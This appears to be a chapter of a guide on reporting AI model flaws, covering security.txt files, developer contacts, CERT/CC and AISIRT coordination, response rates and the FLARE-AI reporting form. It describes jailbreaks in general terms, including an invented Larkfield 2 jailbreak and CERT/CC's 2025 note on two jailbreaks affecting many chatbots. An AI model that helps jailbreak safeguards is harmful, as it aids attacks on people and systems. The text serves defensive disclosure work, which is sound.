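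Having no security.txt file may be better than having an out-of-date one. A report sent to an abandoned address may never arrive, or may reach a stranger, who would then have a working method if the report describes a jailbreak. An attacker who has broken into a website can also rewrite its security.txt and collect the reports. Finders should therefore check the signature, compare the file with older copies and note whether the file's address redirects to another site. For the same reason, they should not rely on the file when reporting a break-in at the website itself.

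Under these checks, a finder had two reasons to reject an old file that OpenAI still had on one of its servers on 8 February 2026. The file had expired on 17 January 2024, and its Canonical line gave a different web address from the one where OpenAI kept it. A report sent to the email address in the file might well have arrived, because OpenAI's later file lists the same email address, but the finder could not have known that from the old file alone.

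### How many sites have a valid file

Few websites have a security.txt file. Helme (2026), in *Top 1 Million Analysis June 2026*, counted 9,927 valid files among 819,002 popular sites that responded on 13 June 2026, or about 1.2%. A 2025 survey by HTTP Archive, which collects data on how websites are built, put the share at 1.82% of desktop sites and 1.72% of mobile ones.

In URIports' *Follow-Up on Security.txt Adoption* (2025), 12,510 of the top million domains had a security.txt file, and only 44% of those files met the standard. About 45% had no expiry date, and another 13% had one that had already passed. In HTTP Archive's survey, about 25% had no expiry date. The surveys used different samples, which may explain some of the gap, but by either figure a finder will often come across a file that doesn't show whether it is current. Only about a third of the files in HTTP Archive's survey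 linked to a policy, which is where any rule about model behaviour would be.

The surveys differ more widely on growth. Helme found about 10% more valid files than in 2022, while URIports found that the number of domains with a file had nearly doubled since April 2024. Both found that the file is still rare.

Large companies can adopt security.txt quickly. Neef and colleagues found the file at 10 of the 40 DAX companies in spring 2023 and at 35 of the same 40 in January 2025. Adoption was lower among the hardware makers in Hartwork Blog's *Most IT companies fail to serve security.txt for RFC 9116 in 2025* (2025). A maintainer of libexpat, a widely used piece of software, checked 50 companies that build it into their products and found that 39 had no file.

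A company can publish a security.txt file without having a process for handling reports. Eight of the 35 German companies with a file had no public disclosure programme, and one company told Neef and colleagues that it had put up the file while it was still working out how to handle reports.

A published address is still much better than a guess. In the 2023 round of the study, four companies completed the questionnaire by email, and all four answers came from the ten security-team addresses that the researchers had looked up by hand. These were replies to a survey, not to vulnerability reports, so they show only that somebody reads the mailbox. Many security teams also said their address was only for vulnerability reports, which is discouraging for a finder whose report concerns a model's answers.

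### What AI developers' files contain

Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI have each published a security.txt file. So has Together AI, which runs other developers' models for its customers. The table shows what each file contained on the date given.

| Company | Date of copy | Contacts listed | Expiry date | Where to send model behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 27 June 2026 | A form on HackerOne | 31 December 2026 | Not stated |
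| OpenAI | 14 November 2025 | Bugcrowd, then disclosure@openai.com | None | Not stated |
| xAI | 12 February 2026 | vulnerabilities@x.ai | 7 June 2026 | safety@x.ai, outside the Contact field |
| Together AI | 4 June 2026 | Its HackerOne programme | 2 May 2027 | Not stated |

OpenAI signs its security.txt file, which few organisations do, but the copy checked had no expiry date, which the standard requires. The file's Policy line links to the policy for ordinary security weaknesses, not to the form for reporting model behaviour.

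Anthropic's file is valid and was up to date when checked. Its only contact is the submission form that Anthropic offers alongside its bug bounty. For a jailbreak, the useful part is the Policy link, which leads to a February 2025 page where Anthropic welcomes reports of jailbreaks and safety issues at its older address, usersafety@anthropic.com. The address appears just below the page's exclusions, which cover "adversarial testing of our models" and problems with the content of answers, so a finder might reasonably stop reading before reaching it.

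Anthropic's *Public Vulnerability Reporting* (2026), a help page from March, offers a separate form for universal jailbreaks that draw out information about biological threats. Anthropic therefore has at least three places to report jailbreaks, and its security.txt lists none of them.

The same policy excludes "widely publicized zero-day vulnerabilities that have no patch". A zero-day is a weakness that becomes known before the software's maker has a fix ready. Anthropic probably means flaws in other companies' software, and it keeps some discretion over all the exclusions. But read literally, this exclusion would also cover many known but unfixed weaknesses, so a finder should explain what is new about the report.

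Only xAI uses the file to redirect reports about model behaviour. It asks people to report jailbreaks and prompt injection to safety@x.ai, the mailbox that Barton-Cooper tried. But xAI put the address in ordinary prose further down the file, although the format allows only fields and comments, so a program that collects Contact lines will miss it even though a person reading the file will see it. xAI also warns that writing directly to security@x.ai, the address anyone following the older convention would guess, may cause delays.

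xAI's security.txt file expired on 7 June 2026 unless the company has renewed it, and under the format's rules nobody should rely on an expired file. On 23 June, xAI was still inviting reports of safety issues with its models on its *Trust & Safety* page. A finder should check the current page for the address before sending anything sensitive.

Third-party copies of these files can mislead too. FireBounty (2023), a directory of disclosure policies, lists a version of Anthropic's file with a different HackerOne form and an expiry date of 31 December 2025. Piao and colleagues took their security.txt files from FireBounty but checked them against each company's own website, and a finder should do the same. Sometimes the website makes the file unnecessary. For example, Mistral AI's contact page linked directly to its vulnerability disclosure programme on 1 June 2026.

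#### Models on other companies' sites

A security.txt file belongs to a website, but a model can be available on many websites or on none. If Example AI publishes its model's weights on Hugging Face, a site where developers share models, it has a page there, but the file at the root of the site belongs to Hugging Face. Foudil and Shafranovich advise shared sites to stop users from creating their own security.txt at the standard address, because a user could otherwise intercept reports meant for the host. Someone using a copy of the weights downloaded to a laptop has no website to check.

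A reseller causes a similar problem. A customer who sees dangerous advice from a model on Together AI's service and looks for a security.txt file there finds Together AI's own HackerOne programme and a Policy line that leads to a privacy page. Neither identifies the developer who trained the model. Together AI is worth telling because it may be able to put a filter in front of the model. But only the developer can correct the next version, so the finder also has to work out who trained the model and look for that developer's file.

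### Could the file have a field for model behaviour?

The format allows for new fields. Someone who wants one submits a name, a short description and a few other details, and an expert decides whether the field would be useful and would fit accepted disclosure practice. The official list, IANA's *security.txt Fields* (2021), names Foudil and Shafranovich as the experts. As of its 7 March 2026 update, the list had gained only two fields beyond the original eight. CSAF links to machine-readable security advisories, and Bug-Bounty shows whether an organisation may pay for reports.

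The Bug-Bounty field in security.txt can appear only once, as "True" or "False", so a developer cannot use it to show that it pays for reports of security weaknesses but not of jailbreaks.

No proposal for a model-behaviour contact appears to have any support. The closest by name, ai-safety.txt, has a different purpose. *The ai-safety.txt Domain AI Safety Declaration* (Fane, 2026) proposes a file in which a website describes its content to AI agents, the programs that browse and act on a user's behalf. The site could declare, for instance, that it has protected its pages against prompt injection. The file would include a security contact for the website, not for a model, so it would not be a place to report jailbreaks. The proposal is an individual's draft, which lapses on 23 January 2027 unless Fane renews it.

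A dedicated field would be easy to add and would let reporting tools distinguish the two kinds of contact. Agreeing on its purpose may be harder. RFC 9116 defines Contact as a way to report security vulnerabilities, and the experts have to judge new fields against established ways of disclosing them. A proposal for a field covering jailbreaks and dangerous answers would probably reopen the argument about whether these are vulnerabilities at all.

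A developer could add its own field today without permission, but programs must ignore fields they do not recognise, so it would work no better than a comment. For now, developers could add a second contact with a comment, as Example AI does. They could also put the address for model reports at the top of the linked policy, above the exclusions.

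## How can a finder reach a developer that publishes no contact?

When a developer has no security.txt file, disclosure programme or address for model reports, a finder has to work out who might read a message and pass it on. The finder can start with the developer and contact others only if nobody answers, because each extra recipient adds to the risk of a leak. The first message should leave out the method, so that it is safe to send to an unfamiliar address. If several attempts over two or three weeks get no useful reply, the finder can ask a coordinator such as CERT/CC to try.

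### Where to look, and in what order

The first place to look is the developer's own website, where pages about trust, security or privacy sometimes give a contact that no directory lists. *The Tragedy of Convenience* (2026), a study of links in text messages that exposed people's personal data, describes reporting instructions found inside privacy policies. One service in the study had a detailed reporting form and an encryption key, but the key had expired nearly three years earlier. A finder who comes across an expired key should ask for a new one, because the company may no longer be able to decrypt messages sent with the old one. A website that doesn't open may mean that the company has closed. Piao and colleagues could not open the sites of two of the 96 vendors without a reporting channel, and thought that those companies might have shut down.

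The finder can next guess an email address. RFC 2142, the older convention behind security@ addresses, also covers abuse@ and support@. Trying these takes very little effort, though Neef and colleagues' emails to security@ addresses often bounced. A bounce at least shows that the message failed, whereas a message to a mailbox nobody reads gives no sign of failure.

A finder can search directories and bounty platforms such as FireBounty, HackerOne, Bugcrowd and Huntr in a few minutes. A small developer may also belong to a larger group that has a security team. In *Exposure and remediation in the French maritime sector* (2026), researchers who found security problems at shipping and port organisations sent three of their reports to a parent group or an industry body instead.

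After that, the finder can look for individuals. Developers usually publish a model card, which describes the model and its known limits, and often a technical paper with the authors' names and email addresses. Somebody who helped train the model will probably understand a report about its behaviour faster than a support desk would. But authors change jobs, and the finder should not send a jailbreak to one who now works for a competitor. The first message to an author should therefore ask only for the right contact and leave out the report.

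A finder can try to reach the developer through a company that hosts or resells the model. Hugging Face gives each model a public discussion page, which is suitable only for requesting a private contact. Developers of openly released models may not see why the details should stay private. *Talking Trojan* (2022), a post on the Cambridge security researchers' blog Light Blue Touchpaper, points out that many open-source projects have no process for handling a report under embargo. A cloud service that sells access to the model probably has a contract with the developer and so knows somebody there. It may also be able to act without the developer. *Whisper Leak* (2025) described a way for an eavesdropper to guess the subject of an encrypted conversation with a chatbot. Microsoft fixed the problem for the models on its Azure cloud service, and its security response centre helped the researchers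 notify other companies. A finder with no relationship with Microsoft may not get as much help.

If the finder and someone at the developer have a mutual contact, a personal introduction can put the finder in touch with the right team in a day. The go-between needs to know that the report is serious, but not how the jailbreak works.

A coordinator or a national computer emergency response team comes last, because it may need time to assess the report and may turn it down. Many countries have such a team, and the one in the developer's own country may already know whom to call. If someone is already using the weakness to cause harm, it would be reasonable to write to the developer, the cloud service and a coordinator on the same day. Reporting to a regulator is a separate step with its own legal consequences.

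### What to put in the first message

The finder usually doesn't know who will read the first message, which may open a support ticket that dozens of contractors can see. Its purpose is therefore to find the right person and a private channel, and the full report can follow once the finder has both. Here is an example of a first message about an invented model, Larkfield 2.

> **Subject: Who should receive a safety report about Larkfield 2?**
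>
> I have found a way past the safeguards of Larkfield 2, using the weights published on 3 August. It works for many kinds of harmful request, including help with attacking computer systems, and succeeded in 62 of 100 attempts. I have no evidence that anyone else is using it, but I think it needs attention this week. I have left out the method because I don't know who reads this address. Please send me the name of the person responsible for model safety or security, and an encryption key or another private way to send the details. I would like to publish a description, without the working prompts, on 1 February, and am happy to discuss that date. I am not asking for payment. You can confirm who I am by calling my university department's main number.

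If the message states the product and version, a support agent can forward it without understanding it. Stating the kind of harm distinguishes it from a complaint about a silly answer. Asking for a named person matters because staff who share a mailbox can acknowledge a report without any of them taking responsibility for it. A proposed date gives the developer a reason to reply, but the finder should offer to discuss it, since a deadline from a stranger can look like a threat.

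The last two sentences are there because many companies receive fake bug reports. *The Tragedy of Convenience* reports that one provider said it was "overwhelmed with the volume of scam bug reports" and had mistaken the researchers' email for another one, although each email they sent included detailed steps for reproducing the problem and a video or relevant data. Plain text without links or attachments looks less suspicious, and a telephone number that the company can look up itself is more convincing than one in the email.

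If the finder leaves out the working prompt, the reader can't check the claim and may ignore it. Stating the success rate helps a little. The finder can also offer a screenshot with the dangerous parts blacked out, which is usually enough to show that the finding is real.

### Keeping a log, with a worked case

A finder should record every attempt, including the date, the address or form used, the message's contents and the result. For example, the finder of the Larkfield jailbreak might keep this log.

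| Day | Attempt | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Searches the website and bounty platforms, finds no contact, writes to security@ | Bounces within a minute |
| 1 | Sends the same message to the address in the privacy policy | Automatic reply with a ticket number |
| 4 | Asks the first author of the technical paper for the right recipient | Automatic reply: the author has left |
| 6 | Writes to the security team of a cloud service that sells access to the model | A person replies on day 7 and offers a private channel |
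| 10 | Asks a former colleague to contact an engineer at Larkfield | No answer |
| 14 | Sends a reminder to the privacy address, quoting the ticket and announcing a referral on day 21 | Automatic reply |
| 21 | Reports to CERT/CC and attaches the log | Waiting |

The cloud service is the most useful contact. It forwards the details to its account manager at Larkfield and adds a filter that blocks the jailbreak for its own customers. The jailbreak still works on downloaded copies of the weights, and Larkfield still hasn't replied, so the finder goes ahead with the referral. The three weeks are a judgement rather than a standard. They allow for somebody being on holiday but still leave time for a coordinator.

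The bounce logged on day 0 means that nobody received the message, so a new address might help. The automatic reply on day 1 means that the message arrived somewhere, so a reminder that quotes the ticket number is worth sending. *The Tragedy of Convenience* makes the same distinction in its results, counting 27 web domains whose operators the researchers could not reach and 132 whose operators did not reply.

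Dates matter too, because some disclosure deadlines run from the first attempt at contact, not the first reply. Mindgard, a security company that tests AI systems, normally publishes 90 days after its first attempts at private disclosure, according to its *Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure Policy*. Under that rule, the Larkfield finder could publish on day 90 even if Larkfield first answered on day 80. If the finder had kept no log, Larkfield could claim it had only ten days' notice, and the finder would have little evidence to the contrary.

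A finder can also use a cryptographic commitment to prove later what the full report contained on day 0, without sending it to anyone that day. The finder runs the finished report through a hash function, which turns any file into a short string of characters, and puts that string in the first message. Changing a single letter of the report would produce a different string, so anyone who later receives the report can run it through the same function and confirm that it is the original. The string does not reveal the text, but someone could guess a very short prompt and check it against the string, so the finder should first add a line of random characters to the file. *Unvalidated Trust* (2025), a study of failures in language models, offers such a commitment to reviewers and affected providers for its restricted archive of full transcripts. The public set has only cleaned-up prompts and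 leaves out the most dangerous details.

### What CERT/CC does with a report

CERT/CC, part of the Software Engineering Institute at Carnegie Mellon University, has taken reports and arranged fixes among vendors for most of its history. It was founded in 1988, just after the Morris worm, a program that copied itself from machine to machine, disrupted thousands of computers on the early internet.

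A finder can ask CERT/CC for help through its online form. CERT/CC usually recommends trying the developer first, so the log is useful here too. It typically responds within 24 to 48 hours, though a decision can take longer. According to CERT/CC's *An Overview of the Coordination Process*, staff first try to verify the report and decide whether to take it on. If they do, they try to contact the developer. They normally give the developer the finder's name and contact details, so a finder who wants to stay anonymous has to say so in the report.

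CERT/CC handles cases on VINCE (Vulnerability Information and Coordination Environment), a web platform where its staff, the finder and the affected developers can message each other privately. The finder can use it to send the working prompt that the first email left out. This will probably be necessary, because CERT/CC gives low priority to reports without a proof of concept and may decline them.

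CERT/CC can't force a silent developer to answer, but it has leverage because it publishes with or without the developer's cooperation. Its *Vulnerability Disclosure Policy* sets publication at 45 days after the initial report, whether or not a patch or workaround exists. CERT/CC (2000) announced this rule in the same words, effective 9 October that year, so the default has lasted a quarter of a century. CERT/CC will shorten the period if attackers are already using the weakness, and lengthen it if the fix requires hard changes, such as a new technical standard. It tells developers its plans beforehand and will negotiate the date with them. If a developer disagrees with its assessment, it publishes the developer's statement too.

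CERT/CC's policy starts the 45 days at the initial report, but its guides for finders start them at CERT/CC's first attempt to contact the developer. In the Larkfield case, if CERT/CC accepted the report and first wrote to the company on day 25, the default publication date would be day 66 under the policy and day 70 under the guides. The difference is small, but a finder who plans to publish on the same day as CERT/CC should ask which date it will use.

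CERT/CC says that finders who submit a report still own their information and may publish it whenever they wish, although CERT/CC has the final say over what appears on its own site. Before publication, it may also share the details with vendors whose products turn out not to be affected, outside experts, its sponsors, and operators of critical infrastructure that it thinks are at risk. Sharing helps when a flaw affects several developers, but a finder whose jailbreak yields instructions for a chemical weapon has reason to ask who will see the prompts before uploading them.

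CERT/CC can also assign a CVE identifier itself if a developer refuses to issue one for its own product. It does this only for eligible weaknesses that it helps to coordinate, which rules out most model behaviours.

#### Which reports CERT/CC declines

Common reasons CERT/CC gives for declining a report include a lack of evidence, a low severity score, a request for only a CVE identifier, and a request for only publication when others have already done most of the coordination. It may also decline a good report because it lacks time and staff.

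The severity score is the hardest test for a model behaviour to pass. CERT/CC uses the "environmental" score from version 2 of the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which runs from 0 to 10. The score depends mainly on damage to confidentiality, integrity and availability, with adjustments for physical or economic harm and for how widely people use the software. Under the published formula, a finding that damages none of those three can score at most 5, even if it could kill someone. If only a few systems run the software, that maximum falls to little more than 1. CERT/CC says it often declines reports about software with very few users for this reason. Finders most need help reaching small developers with no published contact, and those developers are likely to have few users.

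A report to CERT/CC, like one to a developer, should start with any ordinary security effect. The Larkfield jailbreak helps people attack computers, which is at least close to CERT/CC's usual work. A chatbot that recommends a dangerous dose of a painkiller is much further from it. A finder with a well-documented case like that should still report it, but should not wait for CERT/CC's decision before trying other routes.

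If CERT/CC declines, it encourages the finder to keep trying the developer. If that fails too, it says the finder may consider publishing independently, ideally with enough information for users to understand and reduce the danger but without a full proof of concept that others could misuse.

#### The AI security incident response team

In 2021 the Software Engineering Institute produced a set of slides on managing weaknesses in machine learning, *On Managing Vulnerabilities in AI/ML Systems*. In 2023 it set up a separate group for the subject, the AI Security Incident Response Team (AISIRT). Infosecurity Magazine's *Researchers Share Lessons from the World's First AI Security Incident Response Team* (2024) reports that the institute's researchers saw an urgent need for the group that summer. According to Carnegie Mellon University's *Software Engineering Institute Establishes AI Security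 Incident Response Team*, the group analyses and responds to threats and security incidents that arise from AI, and leads research on such incidents and on reducing weaknesses in AI systems.

AISIRT now reviews some reports together with CERT/CC, including those submitted through FLARE-AI, the reporting tool that connects to VINCE. If they think a case warrants it, they arrange disclosure with the affected developers and the companies that build on their models. AISIRT's involvement makes it more likely that someone who understands language models will read a jailbreak report, but the two teams may still decline to arrange disclosure. A report of biased answers may fall outside AISIRT's work, because its name and announced tasks both concern security.

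Lauren McIlvenny, who leads AISIRT, discusses lessons from its cases in Carnegie Mellon University's *CMU Researchers Help Close a Critical Security Gap Across AI Platforms*. She says that many AI flaws have probably gone unreported for lack of a formal structure, and that finders who do report often tell only one company because they are "not looking across all the vendors" for the same weakness. She also thinks AI researchers should learn the security field's methods and adapt them where necessary. Since other vendors may share a weakness, a finder has good reason to tell CERT/CC which other models they tested, including any on which the jailbreak failed.

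### How often developers answer

No study has measured how often AI developers that publish no contact answer reports about model behaviour. The nearest evidence comes from researchers who reported weaknesses, mostly ordinary security ones, to many companies at once and published the results.

The oldest example that includes language systems is from 2021. Nicholas Boucher and colleagues at Cambridge had found that unusual text characters, such as letters that look alike but that computers treat as different, could mislead commercial language-processing systems. Similar tricks could hide malicious changes in source code from a human reviewer. The researchers told four suppliers of language systems about the first problem and nineteen suppliers of programming tools about the second. They wrote in 2022 on Light Blue Touchpaper that most of the affected programming teams took action, some after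 prodding. Of the four language suppliers, only Google had acted by the time the researchers gave a talk about the problem, and they later heard that Microsoft was working on a fix.

The comparison is unusually good because the same team reported two closely related problems at about the same time. The researchers suggested three possible explanations: a difference in culture between programmers and data scientists, the cost and delay of rebuilding a large model, and a lack of press interest in attacks on machine learning. Press interest has surely grown since. The case predates ChatGPT, and four suppliers are too few to support a general claim, so it is a poor guide to how today's developers behave.

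Developers' responses to more recent reports vary widely. *Your Mailbox Is Mine* (2025) describes reports about AI programs that read and answer people's email. All four makers of the software frameworks acknowledged the reports, but only 18 of the 63 application makers did. The developers in this section are probably more like the small application companies than the framework makers. *Whisper Leak* involved 28 providers of language models. OpenAI, Mistral AI, xAI and Microsoft fixed the problem within about four months, but others declined, and several never answered despite repeated follow-ups. Everyone replied to the reports described in *ScrambleMark* (2026), which concerned a way to defeat the hidden marks that identify computer-generated speech.

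Whether a finder gets a response may depend as much on the kind of finding as on the company. xAI dealt with the eavesdropping problem in August 2025, but two months later Barton-Cooper received only an automatic reply from its safety mailbox. Unlike most jailbreaks, eavesdropping is a clear breach of confidentiality. Two reports are too few to settle the question, but they suggest that an established security process doesn't guarantee an answer about model behaviour.

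A reply doesn't ensure a fix either. *Your Mailbox Is Mine* reports obtaining 16 CVE identifiers but withholds them, because the weaknesses were still open at publication and the identifiers could have pointed attackers towards them. The French maritime researchers compared organisations that had received a report with others that had not. Eight months after the emails, about half of the serious problems were gone in each group, and the researchers concluded that a single private email had made no difference.

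That result deserves some caution because a trade newspaper summarised the study soon after the emails went out, which may have prompted some organisations that had received no report to check their systems. The problems were also ones that many companies fix in routine maintenance, which won't happen with a jailbreak nobody has reported to the developer. Even so, the result supports sending reminders and trying a second route instead of treating one email as a completed disclosure.

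### Do personal contacts favour insiders?

Barton-Cooper and Gleave had to contact people they knew on the relevant teams before developers paid attention to their findings. Most researchers can't do that, so relying on introductions favours people who have worked at the large developers or meet their staff at conferences. A pharmacist who notices a dangerous pattern in a chatbot's medical advice may have a more important finding and no way to get it read. Developers lose out too, because they hear mostly from people who look for the same kinds of problem.

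Introductions work because a company that receives hundreds of worthless reports needs some way to choose which to read, and a colleague's recommendation is quick and fairly reliable. Telling staff to ignore recommendations would not help the pharmacist if the shared mailbox were still full of scams.

Having contacts at a developer also doesn't ensure a fix. Gleave has many at the large developers, yet he and Barton-Cooper report that developers listen but dispute how serious the findings are, decide alone when to update their safeguards, and don't guarantee that they will act.

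A public channel lets the pharmacist submit a report on the same terms as everyone else and get a ticket number to follow up. It removes the insiders' advantage only if somebody reads the reports, which takes money and staff, and more bad reports will arrive once the address is public. A coordinator such as CERT/CC can do part of that work. If it checks the pharmacist's report and then writes to the developer under its own name, it vouches for the report as a friend at the company would for an insider. But reports of dangerous answers with no security effect are among those CERT/CC is most likely to decline, and an outsider with such a report still has few alternatives to knowing somebody at the company.

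## What should a report contain, and who passes it to every developer affected?

Developers don't normally pass reports on, so a finder who has told one developer may still have to tell competitors whose models share the flaw, either directly or through a coordinator. The report should let engineers at several companies reproduce the behaviour without asking the finder for more details. FLARE-AI, a free tool released in July 2026, turns a single online form into such a report, but at launch it could deliver reports to only a few organisations.

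### Two jailbreaks that worked on many chatbots

In 2025, the CERT Coordination Center contacted the affected developers after two finders each reported a jailbreak. Its *Various GPT services are vulnerable to two systemic jailbreaks* (2025) describes both in general terms. Each jailbreak worked with almost the same wording on ChatGPT, Claude, Copilot, DeepSeek, Gemini, Grok and Mistral's chatbot, and one also worked on Meta AI.

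CERT/CC notified five developers on 6 March 2025, Meta on 18 March, and X, which it listed as the company behind Grok, on 8 April. It published the note on 25 April, giving the first five developers 50 days to respond but X only 17. Microsoft is missing from the published list of notified companies, although its Copilot is among the affected services.

DeepSeek's is the only reply on the list. The company called the finding a traditional jailbreak, not a vulnerability in the system's architecture, and promised to keep improving its protections. CERT/CC recorded receiving no statement from the other six companies, yet wrote elsewhere in the note that various vendors had provided statements and altered their services to prevent the jailbreaks. Some may have replied privately, but a reader of the note can't tell which chatbots still had the problem.

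CERT/CC considered each jailbreak low severity on its own, but thought the number of affected services made an attack more likely. It often declines low-severity reports about a single product, so a finder who shows that a jailbreak works on several models may be more likely to get its help. One accepted case is weak evidence for this, but testing a few other models takes little time.

### What existing forms ask for

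A finder who contacts the developers without a coordinator has to fill in a different form for almost every recipient. The FLARE-AI paper, which Longpre and colleagues presented at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026, compares 12 prominent reporting systems. Four belong to developers (one to Anthropic, one to Google and two to OpenAI). The others belong to coordinators, government bodies, a bounty platform and public collections of AI failures. The table shows seven of the 12, plus FLARE-AI for comparison. A range means that the number of questions depends on earlier answers.

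| System | Required fields | Total fields | Anonymous reports? |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's security form on Bugcrowd | 4 | 7 | No |
| Anthropic's form on HackerOne | 5 | 9–20 | Yes |
| Google's AI bounty form | 8–9 | 10–12 | No |
| AI Incident Database | 7 | 19 | Yes |
| CERT/CC | 13 | 23–29 | Yes |
| CISA, the US cybersecurity agency | 18–20 | 28–45 | No |
| MITRE ATLAS, which collects attacks on AI systems | 15 | 53 | No |
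| FLARE-AI | 6 | 17–30 | Yes |

Of the original 12 systems, only the three marked "Yes" accept anonymous reports. Nine have a route to public disclosure, and eight have a process for coordinating with other organisations. Those eight include Anthropic's and Google's forms and OpenAI's security form, but the researchers found little evidence that developers share reports with competitors.

Parts of the survey may be out of date, because the researchers looked at most of the forms between July and September 2025 and developers change their channels often. One of the 12 also had no public form. It is a reporting framework from the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) that some governments use internally.

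Between June and August 2025, the team also consulted 49 experts from 32 organisations. Fourteen were academics, nine worked for AI companies, and the rest came from coordinators, incident databases, bounty platforms and policy groups. In some sessions, security researchers tested an early version of FLARE-AI by using it to report real flaws they had already found.

Longpre and colleagues identified five problems from the survey and these conversations. Many AI researchers did not know which channels existed, and even more had not heard of coordinators such as CERT/CC. Those who found a channel often couldn't tell whether their finding was in scope, partly because organisations classify flaws and harms differently. The forms collected inconsistent information and often missed details that engineers need. For instance, only CERT/CC's and Google's forms included a question about publication,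 although recipients said they needed to know whether a finding was already public or soon would be. The first recipients of reports also tended not to pass them on, and most forms gave no guidance on material that is illegal to possess.

Finders wanted a short reporting form and warned that many required questions would put people off, while recipients wanted enough detail to sort reports and act on them. Both requests are reasonable, and a form that satisfied only one group would probably fail.

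### How FLARE-AI works

FLARE-AI accepts reports of any flaw in any general-purpose AI system. Its form has eight steps and opens with three yes-or-no questions:

- Has the flaw already caused harm?
- Could someone with bad intentions use it?
- Does it involve child sexual abuse material, real or synthetic?

If the answer to the last question is yes, the form does not accept the report and directs the finder to the appropriate authorities. Possessing such material can be a crime even for someone who only wants to report it, so a finder who attached it as evidence could create legal trouble for everyone involved. Of the 12 systems, only the AI Incident Database's form had guidance on this, though Google sends researchers to a separate page for illegal content.

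Child-safety experts recommended two parallel reports. The evidence would go to a specialist body, such as the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children in the United States or the Internet Watch Foundation in Britain. A second report, with the abuse material removed, would go through FLARE-AI. The paper's design instead blocks the report entirely. This is legally safer, but the developer may not learn that its model is at fault unless the authority that receives the evidence tells it.

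For every other report, the first two answers determine its type (real-world incident, security incident, vulnerability or hazard) and which questions follow. For example, questions about attackers appear only if someone could plausibly misuse the flaw. The finder must complete six fields and can fill in up to 30. When the finder selects a model, the form shows links to the developer's policies, which makes it easier to name the rule that the behaviour breaks.

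In the last step, the finder can download the report without sending it, or choose who should receive it. The form preselects developers, coordinators and databases that match the report, and the finder can change the selection. Longpre and colleagues planned to deliver reports through automated connections and official email addresses. Developers would receive the full technical account, and incident databases only the public information.

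### A sample report

The example below uses an invented model, Larkfield 2, and a behaviour harmless enough to describe in full. The first six rows match the six fields FLARE-AI requires, and the others are optional.

| Part of the report | Entry |
|---|---|
| Reporter | Reference AB-14 (contact details optional) |
| System | Larkfield 2, version of 3 August 2026, on the developer's website with default settings |
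| Time | 14 September 2026, 09:10 to 11:40 UTC |
| Kind of flaw | False information |
| Description | When someone asks for an animal poison helpline in Malta, the model often makes up a telephone number |
| Impact | Delay in an emergency, with possible harm to pets |
| Steps to reproduce | Start a new conversation and enter: "My dog has eaten grapes. Which poison helpline can I ring in Malta?" |
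| Expected behaviour | A working number, or an admission that the model doesn't know one |
| Failure rate | 31 made-up numbers in 100 attempts |
| Other models tested | Example AI's chatbot: 12 in 100. Norvane Chat: 0 in 100 |
| Policy | Larkfield's rule against inventing emergency contacts |
| Evidence | A text file with all 300 answers and the conversation identifiers |
| Disclosure | Not public. Sent to all three developers on 15 September. Publication planned for 1 December |

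The conversation identifiers let the developer find the exact exchanges in its logs. In the consultation, developers asked for something more reliable than a typed identifier, such as an automatically generated link. The row for expected behaviour is useful because made-up answers are a familiar weakness, and the developer might not otherwise see what the finder is objecting to.

Larkfield 2 failed in 31 of 100 attempts, so its true failure rate is probably between about 22% and 41%. The clean result for Norvane Chat doesn't rule out a failure rate of 2% or 3%, so the report should give the count and not call the chatbot "unaffected". It is still worth telling Norvane's developer, because its engineers can run far more tests.

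Academics in the consultation pointed out that one person's view can understate the harm. Excessive flattery or slightly wrong information may seem minor in a single conversation but become serious across millions. FLARE-AI therefore rates severity separately for individuals and for society. Larkfield's made-up numbers might rate low on both, but a model that slightly misstates voting rules would probably rate much higher for society than for any one voter.

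FLARE-AI saves the report in JSON-LD, a format that labels each entry so that software can sort it. Part of the Larkfield report, with labels from the paper's example, would look roughly like this:

```
"@type": "flare:AIFlawReport",
"schema:name": "Larkfield 2 makes up helpline numbers",
"flare:aiSystem": [{"name": "Larkfield 2", "version": "2026-08-03"}],
"flare:classification": {
  "flare:realWorldHarm": false,
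  "flare:maliciousUse": false,
  "flare:csamInvolved": false
}
```

A recipient's software could use these lines to send the report to the right team, or to find other reports about the same version. That works only if finders answer the opening questions consistently, and they may not. In the paper's example, a researcher recovers part of a commercial model's weights during a test, and the report records that real-world harm has already occurred. Many finders would have answered "no", because the test injured nobody and cost customers nothing.

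For a dangerous jailbreak, the finder should prepare two versions of the report. The full version, with the working prompts and the models' unedited answers, is for developers whose models are affected. The other version leaves out the prompts and answers and is for everyone else who has reason to know. A finder who has signed a bounty's confidentiality terms should check them before sending either version.

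### What was live in July 2026

Zhu, Ghosh and Longpre (2026) announced the tool as a working demo on 1 July in *AI Needs a Better Way to Report Flaws, So We Built One*. The form, downloadable report and list of suggested recipients worked, but delivery to most recipients did not, because only a few organisations had agreed to take reports directly and the team was still building the other connections. A finder who selected a dozen developers therefore could not assume that any of them had received the report.

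CERT/CC handles cases on a private platform called VINCE. If it takes up a report, its staff can look for the same weakness in other products, according to Carnegie Mellon University. They may also publish a note even if a developer refuses to call the behaviour a vulnerability, as happened with the 2025 jailbreaks.

A month after the launch, Barton-Cooper and Gleave still described FLARE-AI as early-stage and dependent on developers choosing to take part. Neither the paper nor the launch announcement gives the number of reports the public has filed, and Longpre and colleagues leave the tool's effect on reporting rates and response times to future research. The evidence that it helps therefore comes from its builders and the people they consulted. The builders consulted mainly North American and European organisations, so there is less reason to expect developers such as DeepSeek to connect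 to it.

The FLARE-AI form is useful even if the site doesn't deliver the report, because a finder can write the report once, download it and send it by hand. Zhu and colleagues estimate that reporting one flaw to a dozen organisations could take a day or more of filling in forms. Some developers will still want their own form filled in, but copying from a finished report is much faster than starting again. The site's guide to 15 reporting systems explains when to use each one.

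### Other ways to reach several developers

FLARE-AI carries out part of an earlier plan. *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (2025), by Shayne Longpre and 33 co-authors, proposed a standard flaw report and a coordination centre for flaws that may affect many developers at once. In *General-Purpose AI Needs Coordinated Flaw Reporting*, Longpre and Appel explain that the centre would send each report to everyone who could help with a fix, including the suppliers of training data, the sites that host models and the companies that build applications on them. The public would learn of the flaw after a delay. For sensitive flaws, the centre would set the delay and handle requests to extend it.

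The main difference is that the centre would make decisions, while FLARE-AI is a form and does not. If one developer blocks a jailbreak in a week and another asks for six months, the centre would decide when to publish. It would need staff, money and enough trust that developers accept its publication dates.

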